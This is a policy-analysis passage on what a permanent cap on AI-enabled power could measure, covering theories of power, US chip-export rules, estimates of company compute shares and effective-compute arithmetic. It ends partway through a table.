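# What a Permanent Cap on AI-Enabled Power Should Measure

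## What would a cap on AI-enabled power have to measure?

A cap on AI-enabled power is a binding limit on how much of a stated quantity one actor, whether a state, a company or a person, may hold or use. People who propose such caps want them to be permanent because they expect advanced AI to let a few actors gather power and then keep it. A treaty can limit a state's warheads because inspectors can count them, but inspectors cannot count power directly. The drafters of a cap therefore have to choose something they can count, such as chips, megawatts, dollars or votes, and hope that it rises and falls with power.

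### Why AI might concentrate power

Rulers and owners have always needed other people to get things done. According to Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon takes about 1.5 million to run. Workforces of that size restrain whoever is in charge, because workers can strike, soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can stall. Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who pay taxes.

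AI systems that do the work of employees, soldiers and officials would weaken all of these checks at once. A small group with a large AI workforce could run a company, an army or a ministry without persuading many people that its aims were acceptable, and in the worst case it could carry out a coup. Hadshar also describes a feedback loop in which the first developer to automate AI research uses its systems to build better ones and leaves its competitors behind. None of this is certain. Hadshar notes that the loop could fizzle out and that strong competition could give many groups equally good models.

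### Power as a stock and power as a relation

Political scientists disagree about what power is, which matters to anyone who wants to cap it. One camp treats power as a stock of resources, so an actor's power is the total of its people, territory, money and soldiers. David Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, traces this view to the eighteenth century and finds it in recent theory too. John Mearsheimer, for example, equates a state's power with the material assets available to it, above all the armies that can conquer and hold land.

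The other camp treats power as a relation between actors. Its classic statement, from 1957, is by Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can make B act in a way B otherwise would not. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from his professor leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is zero and the professor has no power over whether Jones reads it. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. Dahl calls the professor's right to fail students the base of the power. The base has no effect until somebody uses it, as the professor does by making the threat.

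A cap should limit leverage, an actor's ability to get its way against the resistance of others. This idea is relational, like Dahl's, and closer still to that of the sociologist Max Weber, who included resistance in his definition. Dahl's formula shows why no inspector could measure leverage directly. M has a value only for a particular pair of actors and a particular response, and one of its two probabilities always concerns something that did not happen. The values also cannot be added together. Dahl can bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying. Dahl thinks we cannot say which has more power unless we are willing to treat the two relationships as comparable. An inspector certifying a company's total M would face the same difficulty with every customer, rival and government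 the company deals with.

So drafters have to fall back on resources as a stand-in for power. Mearsheimer argues for counting resources on the grounds that relational power can be measured only after a contest has ended. Baldwin rejects this, saying that analysts can estimate capability in advance, though with difficulty. Mearsheimer's argument still partly applies to a cap, because a limit that takes effect only once an actor has prevailed comes too late. Baldwin also accepts that resources help in estimating power, as long as nobody mistakes them for power itself.

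Stand-ins for power work in some contests and fail in others. Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) asks why strong states so often fail against weak ones. One explanation is that the strong state used its resources badly. Baldwin prefers another, that its resources suited a different contest, as a winning hand at bridge may lose at poker. Nuclear weapons deter a nuclear attack, but a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with them would lose. Baldwin also denies that politics has any equivalent of money. The owner of an oil field can easily exchange it for a factory, but a state with a nuclear deterrent will struggle to convert that into leadership of the Third World.

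AI may weaken Baldwin's argument. If the same chips can run a researcher today and a drone pilot or a tax inspector tomorrow, AI labor would come closer to a political currency than anything he was considering in 1979. This is conjecture, but a cap on a single number depends on something like it being true.

### Six candidates, each in several versions

Six quantities are plausible stand-ins for leverage:

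- Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could in principle follow them from the factory.
- Energy is a step further back. Data centers draw a great deal of electricity, and a cap could limit the megawatts that one actor devotes to AI.
- AI labor is the work that deployed AI systems do, adjusted for quantity, speed and quality. It lies closest to the original worry about replacing people, and it is harder to see from outside than a building full of chips.
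- Wealth buys most of the other five, and tax offices already have practice in assessing it.
- Military capability is the ability to fight and to threaten, which Mearsheimer and other realists regard as the core of power.
- Formal decision authority is the recognized right to decide: votes, board seats, offices, vetoes. A cap here would restrict what an actor may decide and leave its possessions alone.

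The choice of metric determines who is over the limit. At 30% of the world total, a cap on national income would not require any country to give anything up, because according to Hadshar none earns more than a quarter of global GDP. A cap on compute at the same level would put the United States far over the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates the American share of AI compute at about 75%, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, warns that choosing a metric is never neutral, because the choice shapes who looks powerful.

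Drafters also have to decide whether to measure a stock, the amount an actor has at one moment, or a flow, the amount it uses or earns over a period. A 2024 report on compute governance, as the University of Cambridge summarized it, sketched a way to measure a stock, an audited international registry of AI chips that would show how much compute each nation and company possesses at any one time. The proposal in Keep the Future Human, an essay in favor of hard limits on AI, includes a limit on a flow, the rate of inference (running a trained model to get work out of it). That limit applies to each AI system, though, so one company could presumably own a great many systems that comply. Confusing stocks with flows leads to mistakes. Kitchen points out that anyone who judges armed forces by current spending overlooks the weapons a state bought in earlier years.

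A cap can limit an actor to a percentage of the world total (a share cap) or to a fixed amount (an absolute ceiling). A proposed 5% compute threshold is a share cap, while the country caps in the US government's chip-export rules were absolute ceilings. A share cap lets an actor grow as the world total grows, but regulators need to know everyone's holdings, including secret ones. With an absolute ceiling, regulators need to know only the holdings of the actor being capped, but technical progress can soon make the ceiling too loose or too tight.

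A cap would also have to measure both who owns chips and who uses them. A state may leave a stockpile idle, and a count of use alone would miss it even though the state could switch it on in a crisis. Cloud customers run chips they don't own, so a count of ownership alone would miss a customer who rents more than anyone owns.

### Four tests and Goodhart's law

How should one choose? Four questions apply to every candidate.

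A cap would have to measure something inspectors can count, but even familiar statistics depend on how they are calculated. Kitchen recalls that in 2014 Nigeria's statisticians rebased the country's GDP, which raised their estimate of it by 89%. Such a revision would have put a country just below an income cap over the limit, even though its actual income had not changed.

The quantity a cap measures should track leverage, meaning that it should change closely in line with changes in leverage. Military spending tracks leverage badly. Cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all increase it, as Kitchen observes, but add nothing to what the armed forces can do.

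A cap would have to measure whether an actor can get around it with uncapped resources, either by conversion or by substitution. Conversion turns an uncapped resource into the capped one, as when a rich company under a chip limit buys more chips. Substitution uses an uncapped resource in place of the capped one, as when a company uses better algorithms instead of more chips. The speed of conversion matters a great deal. Breakout time is how long an actor now under the cap would need to exceed it once it stopped complying, and a breakout time of a month gives other actors little chance to respond.

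A permanent cap would need a measure that stays valid over time. Baldwin remarks that neither oil nor uranium was a power resource before the nineteenth century, because no one had a use for them. A permanent cap set in 1750 would have ignored both. Voting rules can also go out of date. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, describes as work in progress, considers an international AI project that might grow into a world government. Under a rule of one person, one vote, the country that increased its population fastest, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robot child-rearers, could seize control. The note proposes fixing each country's voting weight in advance, though Forethought concedes that these weights could end up far out of proportion to the countries' populations.

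A quantity might do well on all four criteria on the day of signing and still fail later, because a limit changes the behavior of those who live under it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. In Kitchen's example of step counters, a FitBit reduces the aim of being healthy to a daily number of steps, and the wearer can then forget about health and attend to the steps. Under a cap, the actor instead wants a low count and high leverage. If regulators limit the number of chips, a company will buy fewer, faster ones. Past data may not reveal this problem, because nobody had a reason to hold the number down while the data accumulated.

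### The closest existing comparison

Few writers have compared measures for a permanent cap on one actor's power. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-enabled power concentration. Much of the evidence on each measure therefore comes from related cases designed for other purposes, such as chip-export controls, arms treaties and indices of national power.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is about two pages in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The report examines a proposed security processor on AI chips that would let outsiders verify what a chip has computed and could also block forbidden computations. Under the heading "balance of power guarantees", it lists seven ways, four of them caps, for major states to assure one another that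 none will use AI to get too far ahead.

One kind of cap would limit technical inputs: the size of a model, the size of its data set, or the total number of operations in its training. Aarne and Petrie consider this relatively feasible. But algorithms keep improving, so the same inputs yield more and more capability. Such a cap would also leave some of the feedback loop in place, because a state with more compute overall could use its surplus to run AI research assistants, which would find better algorithms, which would make better assistants.

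Aarne and Petrie propose a cap on total deployed data-center compute to dampen that feedback loop. It would not need the special processors, because tracking chips through the supply chain would be enough. They name no separate weakness in this cap and say only that it would mitigate some of the feedback. Their point about algorithms seems to apply here too, since two states with equal data centers but unequal algorithms would not have equal AI.

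A cap on measured capabilities would limit how well a state's models may score on tests. This would do more to stop one state from gaining a lead in capability, since better algorithms would show up in the scores. But the tests would have to work even when developers try to fool them, which Aarne and Petrie call technically quite difficult, and, as Goodhart's law suggests, every developer near the limit would have a motive to try. Even if the scores were accurate, a state with more compute or more efficient algorithms could deploy equally good models far more widely and take the economic and military gains.

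Finally, states could agree to keep their armed forces at roughly their present size, which would rule out huge fleets of new drones. Outsiders could check this relatively easily. The cap works only if a state needs to build new hardware to turn AI into military advantage. Aarne and Petrie doubt that it always would, since better strategy, cyberattacks or very effective persuasion might not require any. They also expect the guarantee to weaken if the states' technology and economies drift far apart, and they warn that a state might quickly convert a large civilian drone fleet to military use.

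Aarne and Petrie do not rank the four caps, and they say that states could combine them. The two caps on computing are more practical to check but do not limit algorithms, while the cap on measured capability covers algorithms but is the hardest to check. The remaining three options do not require states to choose a measure, because states would instead share their leading models, hold vetoes over one another's AI development, or pool frontier work in a single international project. The list does not cover companies or individuals, and it does not include energy or wealth as measures.

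## Can each actor's computing power be counted?

Most people who want a hard limit on AI start with compute. The standard case for this is in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the report behind the chip registry that the University of Cambridge summarized. AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who has a data set, an algorithm or a finished model can give away a copy and still have it. But a chip in one company's data center can't also be in another's, and a supplier can refuse to provide one.

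Large AI projects are also hard to hide, because they need thousands of specialized chips in big buildings that draw a lot of power. A handful of firms dominate the design and fabrication of these chips and the production of the lithography machines that print them. A regulator with those firms' sales records would know about nearly every advanced chip from the day it left the factory.

Sastry and colleagues add that people can easily measure, report and verify computing power. This is nearly true of a single chip but much less true of a company's whole fleet, where the hardest part is deciding which chips are the company's.

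### Adding up different chips

AI companies use Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Huawei's Ascend and others. Some are many times faster than the rest, so a cap on the number of chips would do little to limit computing power. Regulators and researchers instead measure chips in a common unit.

The US government's unit is total processing performance, or TPP: a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication is there because a chip can get through more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. A chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long gets the same score. For Nvidia's H100, a common data-center chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

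1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,800 TPP per chip ≈ 50,000 chips

The second line converts the national quota in the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export policy, into H100s.

Export law counts only chips that meet a performance threshold. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025), a chip qualifies as advanced if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance density is also high enough. Ten chips just under 1,600 would together match an H100 in TPP, but none of them would count. Any cap needs a floor of this kind so that inspectors don't have to count laptops, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Ten weak chips are a poor substitute for one strong chip today, but a permanent cap would give people a reason to make them a better one.

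Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For a chip that cannot handle 8-bit numbers, Epoch uses its 16-bit speed. That seems to give such a chip about half the credit it would get in TPP, so a company's total can depend on which unit is used.

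Both units use the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which don't account for memory speed. To write an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. Training is more often limited by arithmetic, which is why Epoch AI regards its conversions as most accurate for training. But the original worry behind a cap on power was huge numbers of AI workers, and running those workers is inference, where the conversions are least reliable.

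TPP also leaves out networking. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, so ten thousand well-connected chips can do jobs that ten thousand scattered ones can't, even though their TPP is the same. Software affects performance as well. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power by rated speed, but Epoch warns that rated speed may not reflect real performance. In January 2025, American officials began asking some exporters to state a chip's memory bandwidth and whether the buyer planned to combine the chips into a cluster, but they left these facts out of the TPP count. A company near a TPP limit would presumably buy the chips with the best memory and connections.

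### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion is the closest any government has come to capping compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, published it on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world and separately controlled the most powerful unpublished models. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, analyzes the rule in detail.

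Some countries could get a license more easily than others. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy more or less freely. Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal. Every other country, including Switzerland and India, got a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve sales within the quota and would refuse any beyond it. A government that gave the US government certain assurances could double its quota to 1.58 billion TPP, or about 100,000 H100s.

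Large American and allied cloud companies could apply for a special status that let them build data centers abroad with no TPP limit. A company with this status could place no more than 25% of its computing power outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Small orders were exempt, so any one buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

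The rule did not cap the power of the most powerful actors. It set no ceiling on compute in the United States or on the total that an American company could own, and one of its stated aims was to preserve American technological leadership. Its national quotas were also much looser than they looked. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips going to companies with the special status did not count against the host country's quota. Google now owns roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. Under the 7% rule, a company with a fleet that size could have put 350,000 of them in a single country, seven times the country's quota. Thirty unrelated buyers, each staying within the exemption for small orders, could also have brought in as much as a whole national quota every year without applying for anything.

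BIS may not have minded, because it aimed to steer chips towards companies it trusted, and for that purpose a data center's owner matters more than its location. But location matters a good deal for a cap on what states hold, since a government can seize what is on its territory.

The quotas were never tested. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but BIS, under the next administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Perkins Coie had called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued.

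### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that created its replacement. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) dates the release to November 16, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the new rule took effect on November 19. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, but BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 and may still change it.

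The replacement deals with a gap in the older controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in, say, Malaysia. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export law because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100s. Chips already installed come under the rule if the data center later starts serving such customers. If a data center won't tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier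 is presumed to know that it provides those companies with more than the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the limit also covers a middleman who trains or provides models for a restricted company. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

The rule also introduces location-based licensing for a few countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and, under separate terms, the United Arab Emirates. American companies shipping to their own data centers in the first five are exempt if they file monthly reports.

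This rule is the first serious attempt to base a compute limit on use, and drafters of a cap could learn from it. It covers capacity in one data center or across "linked" ones that share work or data, which stops a customer from splitting a large order among neighboring buildings. It does not seem to cover a customer who rents 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Closing that gap would take an industry-wide register of customers. The rule also depends on data centers finding out who really owns their customers. WilmerHale observes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently believing it needed one, so the rule's legal basis may be weak.

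### Who would be over the line?

All these American rules limit foreigners. In September 2026, Greg Jensen, co-chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, made a proposal that would apply to American companies. He argued that regulators should watch any company with more than about 5% of US or world compute and treat it like a systemically important bank, whose failure could bring down others, according to Yang Chen's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026), which draws on an interview Jensen gave to The Information. Jensen makes the same proposal in a paper with Bridgewater's chief executive and several colleagues, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026).

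Jensen's 5% threshold triggers supervision, so a company could grow past it if it accepted the supervision. He also said that a ceiling on how much compute one company may own would be acceptable, and compared it to position limits, which stop a single trader from holding too much of a market. Yang gives no figure for that ceiling.

The table below tests lines at 5%, 10% and 20% against Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. Most of the ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and its supporting documents. Those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are Epoch numbers reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). The use figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The percentages are calculated by dividing ownership by the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that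 manufacturers had sold by then, and use by the 16 million or so that were probably running, a figure from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Company | Owned, in millions of H100-equivalents | Share of chips sold | Used by its leading AI lab, in millions (90% interval) | Share of chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
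| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | no estimate | |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 12–13% | no estimate | |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11% | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | no estimate | |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 (0.81–0.87) | 4% | no estimate | |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 | 3% | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4% |
| OpenAI | very little | near 0% | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Anthropic | very little | near 0% | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7% |

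Google is the only company that owns more than 20% of the world's AI compute. An ownership threshold of 10% would also cover Microsoft, Amazon and, narrowly, Meta. A 5% threshold would add Oracle, also narrowly, but not CoreWeave, the largest of the specialist companies that rent out Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that the top five together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

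Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. Google's place looks fairly safe. Epoch estimates that Google has 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents of chips it designed itself, and at the bottom of that range, with everything else unchanged, Google would still hold about 22%. CoreWeave's range is narrow because the company has published its chip counts and power capacity. For most of the others, Epoch relies on financial data. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue, divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch raised its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11% to about 13% because the lower figure implied, implausibly, that Meta had spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia.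 The adjustment is sensible, but under a 10% cap a judgment of that kind could determine whether Meta had to sell chips.

China's total is even less certain. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding these to the official count puts Chinese companies at about 6.5% to 13% of the world total, so whether China would breach a 10% national cap depends on how many chips are missing from the official records. The United States is clearly far over all three lines.

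Inspectors with legal powers could count computing power much better than a research institute that reads earnings reports, because they could demand sales records and visit data centers. Working from outside, Epoch AI had by September 2026 located 86 sites holding an estimated 44% of global AI compute, according to its *AI data centers*. Inspectors would need rules for cases that Epoch settles informally, such as shared ownership and unsold stock. SpaceXAI shares ownership of its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with outside investors, and Meta plans a joint venture for its Hyperion site. If the cap ignored joint ventures, a company near the limit would form one to stay under it. Nvidia ended 2025 with $21 billion of unsold stock.

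The figures are also already out of date. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that newly added capacity was doubling every nine months. At the end of 2025, a Diffusion Rule quota of 50,000 H100s equaled 0.25% of all AI chips sold, and that share shrinks every month.

### Owners, renters and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so a count based only on ownership would show them with almost none. Jensen, an early investor in both according to Gestión's *Gurú de inversiones lanza sombría advertencia sobre auge de la IA*, wants oversight of companies that "control" compute, in HedgeCo.Net's wording. That could mean either the companies that own the compute or the ones that rent it.

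Counting use instead of ownership produces a very different ranking. OpenAI comes first, Google's DeepMind is close behind, and Anthropic is third. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and probably Meta's lab exceed a 5% threshold, and nobody is near 20%. OpenAI's median estimate is slightly above 10% and DeepMind's is almost exactly 10%, but the intervals are so wide that either lab could be above or below that threshold.

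Even the total is uncertain, because chips take weeks or months to enter service after they are sold. Epoch's figure of 16 million assumes a delay of one quarter. If the delay were two quarters, only about 12 million chips would have been running at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share would then be about 15%, and SpaceXAI would cross the 5% line without adding any chips.

Drafters would also have to say who the user is. Epoch's best guess is that DeepMind uses less than half of Google's chips, because Google rents many of them to customers and needs others for search and advertising. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. The rest would be about an eighth of the world's running chips, more than DeepMind uses alone, so it matters whether the cap counts the lab or its parent. The Diffusion Rule added up everything that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries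 owned, and a cap on use could do the same.

Each actor's computing power is harder to count when the model belongs to one company and the chips to another. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that Microsoft runs, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue but does not control the machines. Including those chips would raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, and Epoch treats 50% as the upper limit. OpenAI's own customers are users too, so a cap that also counted computing power by who uses it would end up measuring what around a billion people get out of a chatbot.

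Renting lets one company use another's compute without any chips being moved. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. The deal would not change a count of compute by owner, but in a count by user, an amount equal to nearly 2% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025 would move from SpaceXAI to Anthropic on the day Anthropic took over. Deals like this could soon become much more important. In a rough illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they use each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach around 80% after five.

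A cap could count computing power by who owns the chips or by who rents them. The owner can switch off a tenant's machines or decline to renew the lease, and still has the chips when the contract ends. A sales register can document this leverage. But the tenant gets the work the machines do in the meantime, and that work is what could replace soldiers and officials.

Owning chips and renting them both matter, so the simplest answer is to count every chip twice, once against its owner and once against whoever rents it, and to hold each company to the limit on both counts. At 5%, seven companies would be over the limit: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic. At 10%, five would be over, with Meta and OpenAI close enough to the limit to contest it. At 20%, only Google would still be over. The drawback is that regulators would need to see rental contracts as well as sales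 records, including contracts between companies in countries that don't trust one another.

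## Does equal computing power mean equal power?

Suppose inspectors established who controls every AI chip, whether as owner or tenant, and found that two companies each controlled 20% of the world's AI compute. They would be equally powerful only if their chips did equally useful work, which depends on software. Aarne and Petrie raised this problem about caps on technical inputs. How serious it is depends on how fast software improves and how long one company can keep an improvement to itself.

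### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets out of each unit of compute. Researchers usually measure it backwards, by asking how much compute it takes to train a model to some fixed level, such as a score on a test. If a new method gets there with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a company with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 300,000. Effective compute combines the two:

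effective compute = compute × algorithmic efficiency

"Algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data counts too. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, suspects that better data explains much of the gain.

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency have tended to rise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 that found efficiency doubled every eight months, a factor of about 2.8 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a factor of about 3.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6, or 9 for frontier models only. Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and most tests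 become too easy within a few years, so nobody can draw a long and reliable trend.

Catching up seems to go faster still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimates that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year. Followers presumably learn from published methods and from the leader's models. This is good news for a cap, since a leader's advantage wears off sooner if others can copy it with little compute.

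### A 20% cap and a six-month lead

Take an actor that holds exactly 20% of the world's compute and is six months ahead in algorithms, which it keeps secret. Everyone else uses the same older algorithms. If efficiency triples every year, half a year's progress is worth √3, or about 1.73, so the actor's share of the world's effective compute is:

0.20 × 1.73 ÷ (0.20 × 1.73 + 0.80) ≈ 30%

At six times a year, half a year's progress is a factor of 2.45, and the actor's effective share is 38%. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates. Its last column shows how low the chip cap would have to be to keep the effective share at 20%.

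| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective share under a 20% cap | Cap on chips that would keep the effective share at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (older work) | 30% | 13% |
| 3.5× (Whitfill and colleagues) | 32% | 12% |
| 6× (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 38% | 9% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 44% | 7% |

Chip share overstates the effective compute of a company whose algorithms have fallen behind. With 20% of the chips and algorithms a year out of date, a company would have only 8% of effective compute if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and 4% if it grows sixfold.

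These figures assume that all the other actors are level with one another. If some are further behind, the leader's effective share is higher, and if one has found the same trick, it is lower. The calculation also applies a number estimated from training to everything an actor does with its chips, though the number may be different for running models. A data insight listed among Epoch AI's *Publications* in November 2026 found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its rated compute grew 2.6-fold. An actor with newer chips may therefore get considerably more work from the same counted total, whatever its algorithms.

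A more basic assumption is that an algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In Ho's figures from their experiments, switching to the Transformer was equivalent to having 6.3 times as much compute for a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as much for a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at modern scale, a discovery multiplies compute by more for an actor with 20% of the world's compute than for one with 2%, and the table understates the problem when the capped actor is the largest. The evidence is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and they extrapolated to 10²³.

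On the other hand, compute helps produce better algorithms. Ho observes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI labs spend most of their compute on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues argue that if compute grew half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can do would also grow half as fast. A compute cap would then slow the capped actor's research. The actor in the example would have to stay six months ahead of rivals that together have four times its compute. That would be hard if the rivals shared their results and much easier if each worked alone.

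### Meek and mighty metrics

A larger effective share doesn't always bring a larger advantage. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works out when a gap in compute stops producing a gap in results. It compares a frontier developer, which spends more on compute every year, with a "meek" developer, whose budget never grows. The meek developer still improves, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better for everyone. In one illustration, compute per dollar grows 1.36-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2.8-fold and the frontier developer's spending 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year for the meek developer and 11.4-fold for the frontier one.

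By a metric, Fogelson and colleagues mean a curve P(C) that gives performance at each level of effective compute C. They ask only that the curve be smooth and never go down. Then they follow the gap between the two developers over time:

gap after t years = P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀), where b > a > 1

Here C₀ is the compute both developers start with, and a and b are the yearly growth factors of the meek and frontier developers, respectively. If the gap shrinks to zero for every choice of a, b and C₀, the metric is meek, and extra spending gives no advantage on it in the long run. If the gap persists, the metric is mighty.

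Any metric with an upper bound, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, is meek. Both developers approach the same maximum, and the leader runs out of room to improve.

Metrics with no upper bound can be meek or mighty. Fogelson and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the shape of the curve, that such a metric is meek exactly when it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithm of the frontier developer's compute is roughly t log b, and the meek developer's is roughly t log a. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b ÷ log a. Taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference, so the frontier developer keeps a fixed lead on log log C. On any metric that grows more slowly, the lead shrinks to zero. Since log log C rises by only about 0.7 when compute goes from 10²⁵ to 10⁵⁰, most unbounded metrics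 that people care about are probably mighty.

The same AI system can seem weak to one user and powerful to another. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each batch to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so over time this engineer will see less and less difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of failure. Jobs can always get longer, so this engineer keeps benefiting from the bigger model. Both outcomes depend on the same underlying error rate. If each step of a job fails with a small probability ε, the longest job an agent can finish at a fixed success rate is proportional to 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

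On a meek metric, the gap closes only in the long run, and it usually widens first. Fogelson and colleagues publish the constants behind their illustration, which they call stylized. With those constants, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks grows for nearly five years, to about 47 percentage points, then takes about five more years to fall below 10. They conclude that export controls on chips would only delay a rival on meek metrics but could hold it back indefinitely on mighty ones.

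### What changes under a share cap

Fogelson and colleagues study a race in which one side pulls ever further ahead. A share cap would stop that. They do not analyze this case, and the extension that follows is not theirs, but it needs only a small change to their method. Suppose a capped actor always has k times as much effective compute as some rival, while both totals keep growing. An actor at a 20% cap facing a rival with 5% has k = 4. The gap in performance is now P(kC) − P(C), and it depends on the type of metric:

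| Metric | Gap at a fixed ratio k | As compute grows |
|---|---|---|
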